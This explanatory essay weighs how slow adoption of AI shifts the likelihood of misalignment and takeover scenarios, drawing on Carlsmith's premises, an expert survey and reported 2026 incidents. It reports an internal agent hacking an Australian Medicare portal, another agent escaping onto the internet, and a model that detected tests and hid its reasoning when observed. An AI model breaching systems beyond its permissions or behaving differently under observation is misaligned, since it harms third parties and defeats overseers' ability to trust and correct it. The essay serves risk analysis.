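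Accidents that serve as warnings also do damage. An AI adviser might mislead a government into terrible policies, or autonomous weapons might malfunction and attack a city. Clarke and Martin describe a scenario in which disasters like these compound and weaken institutions, until AI that is less capable than in their other scenarios can take over. This scenario depends on wide adoption, because an AI adviser can only mislead a government that consults it. Slow adoption would prevent some of these accidents, and so remove both the warnings and the harm they would bring.

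It is hard to predict how people would react to a series of worsening accidents. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent, because states have not treated them as ordinary weapons since 1945. Climate change is a discouraging one, because the problem kept growing even after a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s. Clarke and Martin think AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if a small version of the disaster had already happened, the harm followed quickly from the bad decision, and people were sure in advance that deployment would be catastrophic. A gradual loss of control meets none of these conditions very well.

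### Unused models and unreleased ones

When customers are slow to adopt a released model, outsiders can still examine it. Academics can test it, journalists can publish its mistakes, and the few firms that use it can report what goes wrong, though outsiders lack evidence from important jobs. When a developer withholds a model, outsiders can't examine it at all. High adoption of released models doesn't solve this problem, because a billion people could be using a model that is a year behind the one doing the developer's research.

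In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that withholding a model can do more harm than good. He simplifies the route to takeover into a cycle in which a company uses an AI internally to build a better one, then releases the better one. If the released AI is able and willing to take over, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it to build the next one.

The AI that does the company's research shapes the goals of its successor. Lifland thinks that once a misaligned AI has fully automated that research, a safety check on the successor will probably come too late, even if it is done at release, before the takeover. A takeover from inside the company would require a more capable AI, but he doesn't expect anyone to keep such a useful system unreleased for long.

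The gap between the models AI companies use internally and those they release makes AI more likely to outpace society's ability to understand it, leaves the best systems in very few hands, and gives outside safety researchers only older models to study. Giving selected partners access would provide some of the benefits of full release, but Lifland values full release because it shows what a model can do and makes far more people aware of those capabilities.

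His main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was still withholding when he wrote. He didn't think it posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, and tentatively believed Anthropic should have released it soon after training. He suggests that companies with models that can automate all or nearly all AI research should release them to the public before using them for their own research, which would reverse the usual order.

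Lifland is far from confident about this and gives several reasons why he might be wrong. One is that criminals and terrorists can use a released model too. He agrees that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes the world safer in the short term. Over one to five years he finds the effect less clear, because people also learn about the danger from each release, and more defenders can use the model. The effect may depend on the type of attack. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse to help with them without hindering defenders as much.

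Preventing misuse seems a stronger reason to delay release than he allows, at least for hacking. Early access to Mythos gave selected defenders a lead of several months, which would have been much shorter if Anthropic had released the model as soon as it finished training. This supports giving defenders a head start, but it doesn't support letting the developer's own research agents use the model in the meantime. A company could delay both the release and this internal use, as Lifland would prefer, although it would give up a good deal of progress.

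Releasing models also helps rivals, which Lifland considers plausibly the biggest drawback of release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese developers would be learning from models six months older, so the true gap might stay the same or widen. Delay could therefore slow proliferation. But ChinaTalk also points out that holding back finished models, which is where US regulation seems to be heading, doesn't slow the growth of capability.

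Lifland concedes that delaying releases might be a first step towards slowing development itself. If so, some of the delays he criticises could be justified.

### Where the warnings of 2026 came from

The most serious warnings of 2026 didn't require customers, since the break-ins happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing their models.

The best-documented disclosure concerns a break-in in Australia. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct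 what followed.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the security hole | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

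OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", Information Age reports. A developer can therefore have a very large sample of runs without any customers. A failure that occurs once in 10 million runs would occur about 100 times in a billion. So slow adoption needn't hide a rare failure from the developer, provided somebody reads the records, which in this case took almost two months. But nobody outside the company can read them, and even the agency whose portal the agent hacked seems to have learned of the break-in from OpenAI.

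The year's evidence is biased. Developers give their test agents difficult hacking problems and reduced safeguards, so it is unsurprising that those agents were the ones breaking into systems. Few other organisations have given AI as much freedom, so nobody knows what would have gone wrong if thousands of banks and hospitals had.

Developers' own tests may also become less informative. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but the company released it anyway. If tests stop producing clear warnings, evidence from real use will matter more, and slow adoption by firms will be a greater handicap than in 2026.

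### What people did about them

On July 28, 12 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number later rose to 1,171. They include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories say they are concerned that automated research could make AI progress too fast to control. They don't mention the attack, so it isn't clear how much it influenced them.

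OpenAI mostly responded with better containment. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI had already strengthened its security after the Hugging Face attack, but another agent still found a way onto the internet in September. Containment fixes like these worry Clarke and Martin because they limit what agents can reach without changing the agents' willingness to break rules. They are still worth having, since nobody yet knows how to remove that willingness reliably.

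Australia has gone furthest towards new rules. The parliamentary inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory incident reporting, significant penalties and a regulator that would oversee AI development as well as deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

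None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. The review's wording is also weaker than Albanese's. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders still can't learn much from the incident.

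The United States chose a voluntary approach. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. The accord that six companies signed on September 29 is one page long and creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that they fix problems.

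Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but it is a reasonable question about an accord that nobody can enforce. Evaluators who work inside the companies might see more than a visiting auditor, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. However, Zvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving these evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

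On December 3, the administration met the signatories and announced deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models so that they don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. The monitoring is clearly aimed at break-ins like those of 2026, but the commitments CNA lists don't include telling the public, or even the victim, about a break-in.

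## How to revise a scenario's plausibility if adoption is slow

Suppose that in 2030 most firms still hardly use AI. To judge which misalignment scenarios had become less likely, we would need to know why adoption was slow. AI might make too many mistakes, firms might be unable to reorganise around it or get their lawyers to approve it, or developers might keep their best models to themselves.

### Three reasons for slow adoption

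If AI agents lose track of long tasks, they can't run a shipping company, and they probably can't carry out a secret takeover either. Unreliability makes almost every scenario less plausible, including a takeover by one system. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares AI with aeroplanes. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, few people would die in crashes, because few would fly. Similarly, a company whose cleaning robots killed cats would struggle to sell them.

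Unreliability is sometimes less reassuring than this, because a model could be bad at the messy work customers want and still be good at AI research, where a computer can often check the answer. Customers might also reject a model because it lies to them or exceeds its permissions. That would be evidence that ordinary training produces bad goals, so the goal link of the five-link test would become more plausible even as the power link became less plausible.

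Slow adoption caused by organisational or legal friction is much weaker evidence about what AI can do. A hospital may take three years to approve a model that works well. Until then the model isn't running the hospital, so scenarios that depend on adoption become less likely, but nothing has changed inside the company that built it. Friction can also disappear quickly in an emergency. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could design a vaccine, people would find it very hard not to use them, whatever the rules had been.

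If adoption is slow because developers withhold their best models, the developers' own agents may still be as capable and as heavily used as ever. Scenarios triggered by capability are then as likely as before, or more likely because outsiders can't study the models or use them for defence.

| Reason for slow adoption | Adoption-dependent scenarios | Capability-triggered scenarios | What we would expect to see |
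|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable models | Less likely | Less likely | Firms try AI and give it up, and developers' own agents often fail too |
| Organisational and legal friction | Less likely | About the same | People use AI far more than their employers do |
| Withheld release | Less likely for now | The same or more likely | A wide internal-public gap |

All three seem present in 2026. OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks that take a person a few hours, people use ChatGPT far more widely than firms use AI, and Anthropic has kept several models for its own staff.

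### Adjusting the experts' weights

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The 75 who replied gave an average of 18% to the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which society gradually optimises for the wrong measures. They gave an average of 16% to the second part, in which AI systems seek influence, and 16% to a takeover by a single system. Roughly half of the probability went to war, deliberate misuse and other scenarios.

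Suppose that friction is slowing adoption. We might halve the weight on part 1, which can't happen until AI runs much of society. Part 2 deserves a smaller cut. Christiano's version also needs wide adoption, but the survey described it only as multiple AIs that learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically. That leaves room for AI that gains power inside one company or through crime, so we might cut its weight by a quarter. The single-system takeover keeps its full weight:

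18 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.75 + 16 × 1 = 37

The three scenarios' combined weight falls from 50 to 37, and the single-system takeover's share of it rises from 32% to 43%. The multipliers are invented, and they would change if adoption were slow for other reasons. In this table, all three weights halve if adoption is slow because models are unreliable, while the single-system weight rises by a quarter if it is slow because developers are withholding models from release.

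| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Single system | Total | Single system's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey averages | 18 | 16 | 16 | 50 | 32% |
| Friction | 9 | 12 | 16 | 37 | 43% |
| Unreliable models | 9 | 8 | 8 | 25 | 32% |
| Withheld release | 9 | 12 | 20 | 41 | 49% |

Someone who doesn't know why adoption is slow can average the rows, weighting each by the probability of its cause. With a 50% chance of friction, 30% of unreliability and 20% of withholding, the average total is about 34. Slow adoption lowers the total in every row. Under friction, the single-system takeover would have to become about 1.8 times as likely to offset the cuts to the other two scenarios.

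These weights are each scenario's probability if a catastrophe occurs, not its overall probability. Someone who puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% would assign 5 percentage points to these three scenarios, and friction would reduce that to 3.7. Someone who starts at 1% would go from 0.5 to 0.37 percentage points.

Changes in the conditional weights can be misleading on their own. If the total risk falls from 10% to 8.7% while the probability of a single-system takeover stays the same, that scenario's share of the risk rises from 16% to 18%. A new survey could therefore show experts giving it more weight even though they thought it no more likely than before.

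Preventing one scenario can also give another the chance to happen. A society that avoids a gradual loss of control in the 2030s may still lose control suddenly in the 2040s. If adoption is slow, the multiplier for a single-system takeover might therefore be slightly above 1.

The survey is also more than six years old, so the respondents hadn't seen ChatGPT or the recent work on gradual disempowerment. They also disagreed widely. A quarter gave the single-system takeover 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

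These weights have no obvious replacement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that we lack data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. It also found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried about catastrophe, so a survey of safety researchers may not represent the whole field. Anyone with more recent weights should use them, because the method doesn't depend on these numbers.

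### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance of the catastrophe itself. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. His argument has six premises. He estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities together.

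Only the first column of numbers below is Carlsmith's. The others are invented to show how slow adoption might change his estimates.

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Carlsmith | Friction | Unreliable models | Withheld release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| They have good reasons to do so | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than dangerous ones that still look worth using | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
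| Some systems in use grab power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Humans lose nearly all power for good | 40% | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| This ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **3.0%** | **2.0%** | **5.8%** |

Slow adoption mainly affects Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises. With fewer systems in use, fewer will encounter situations in which they would try to gain power. Those that do will find fewer automated factories, laboratories and vehicles, which Carlsmith expects to be easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers.

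But neither estimate should fall very far. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false partly because he expects people to see warnings and respond to them. Slow adoption could mean fewer warnings, and it would also leave defenders with less AI of their own.

Unreliability also affects the first two premises. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that developers won't have strong reasons to build APS systems, mainly because planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful for most tasks. This possibility would look more likely if firms tried AI agents for years and found little use for them. The probability of the third premise could also fall if cautious customers made flawed systems less attractive to deploy, though it is unchanged in the table.

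Because the estimates are multiplied, slow adoption lowers the risk by the same proportion whatever the values of the premises it leaves unchanged. With the friction column's estimates, the risk is 42% lower whether one thinks developers are 65% or 95% likely to be able to build APS systems. In absolute terms, the reduction is about two percentage points, which is small compared with Carlsmith's uncertainty. He says his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and low and high guesses for each premise give totals from about 1% to 40%. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, used his own numbers and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%.

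Carlsmith has since raised his overall estimate, to more than 10% in May 2022, without saying in the report how much each premise had changed. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post from November 2025, he called the probability that AI destroys humanity's future "double-digit", without the earlier estimate's 2070 deadline. If we start from 10% and apply the same proportional cut for friction, we get 5.8%, so slow adoption would roughly undo his 2022 revision.

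The size of the cut also depends on what counts as deployment. Carlsmith defines it as the point where a system leaves development or testing and gains influence in the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. A model that does its developer's research is hard to classify under this definition. If it counts as deployed, the fourth premise could hold even with no customers, and friction should lower the premise's probability by less than the table shows.

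Carlsmith also discusses "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a training environment and gains influence although nobody chose to use it. This scenario doesn't require all six premises to be true, which is one reason he treats the product of their probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. Slow adoption by firms does little to reduce that extra risk.

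Carlsmith said in an online comment that he meant his report's analysis to cover basically all the main takeover scenarios, fast or slow, with one system or many. He was replying to readers who thought it didn't apply to a sudden takeover by one system, because so much of it concerns decisions to deploy AI. He had discussed deployment decisions, warnings and corrections at length partly to answer people who thought we would be safe as long as no single system suddenly leapt ahead. He wasn't claiming that the danger requires wide adoption.

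### Ten more years

An estimate with a deadline, such as Carlsmith's 2070, can fall simply because the danger arrives later. Suppose that a scenario has a 1% chance of happening each year once AI is widely used. The chance that it happens within 30 years is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If slow adoption delays the start of the dangerous period by ten years, only 20 dangerous years remain before year 30, and the chance by that date falls to 18%. It still reaches 26% by year 40, because the delay postpones the risk without making any later year safer.

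The result is different if people use the ten years to improve alignment methods, security and regulation. The last row assumes that these improvements halve the yearly risk.

| | By year 30 | By year 40 | By year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 26% | 33% | 63% |
| Ten-year delay | 18% | 26% | 60% |
| Ten-year delay that halves the yearly risk | 10% | 14% | 36% |

A ten-year delay alone helps less as the period gets longer. By year 100, it has reduced the chance by only about four percentage points. Halving the yearly risk without any delay would bring the 30-year figure down to 14%, which is lower than the delay alone would bring it. The delay still has some value even if nobody uses it to reduce the risk, since people get ten more years of ordinary life.

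The yearly risk may not be constant. If most of the danger comes when AI first takes over some critical job, such as running the army, society might face a single 20% risk whenever that happens. Delaying the handover by ten years would then leave the total risk at 20%, unless people learned how to do it more safely.

Slow adoption gives this extra time only for scenarios that depend on widespread adoption. A scenario triggered by capabilities may not be delayed at all, and safety research might not keep up with those capabilities. Anthropic warned in its investor prospectus that using AI in its own research could make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

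### Who pays for the next model?

Slow adoption could still delay capability-triggered scenarios by leaving developers with less money to train models.

Slow adoption in 2025 needn't have slowed Anthropic's research much, provided that investors stayed optimistic. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company's revenue that year was $4.6 billion, and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Its operating costs were therefore more than $12.6 billion. Revenue covered at most 37% of them, and the company depended mostly on investors for the rest.

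In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, so revenue covered about 96% of costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year. A collapse in demand would now do more damage. With half the revenue and the same costs, the operating loss would have been about $8.8 billion in six months.

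Even that might not have stopped the research. Some of those costs come from serving customers and would have fallen with demand. Reports before the listing also suggested that Anthropic could raise up to $100 billion by selling shares, enough to cover losses at that rate for more than five years.

Anthropic's plans for the next decade depend much more on growing adoption. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's commitments at $441 billion, while Almazora's headline gives a computing bill of $518 billion. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centres over ten years. That tally includes conditional agreements, so it could overstate what Anthropic eventually spends. It averages about $81 billion a year at most, while Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter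 of 2026.

Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. If adoption is slower than expected, the company might cancel what it can and use the spare processors for its own research, so capability progress could briefly speed up before it slows.

The share of firms using AI also doesn't reliably indicate a developer's income. Anthropic's revenue rose about 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while the Census figure for American firms rose by about 40% in the year to November 2026. Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations spent at least $100,000 a year. A few thousand large customers could pay for a great deal of research while most firms bought nothing, so slow adoption of this kind wouldn't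 necessarily delay a capability-triggered scenario.

Investors' expectations can change faster than adoption does. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a worldwide fall in AI and technology shares as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off quickly. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, even though its revenue was growing rapidly. But Amazon and Google, which both invest in Anthropic, have large businesses of their own, so they could keep paying for longer than investors who need a quick return.

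A shortage of money would probably slow the growth of capability but not stop it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the best AI's capability is 80 and rises by 5 points a year. Half of that rise comes from spending more on computing power and half from better methods. If slow adoption halves the contribution from spending, capability rises by 3.75 points a year. This delays a scenario with a threshold of 85 by four months and one with a threshold of 100 by 16 months. The delay would be longer if developers also had to cut the experiments they need to find better methods.
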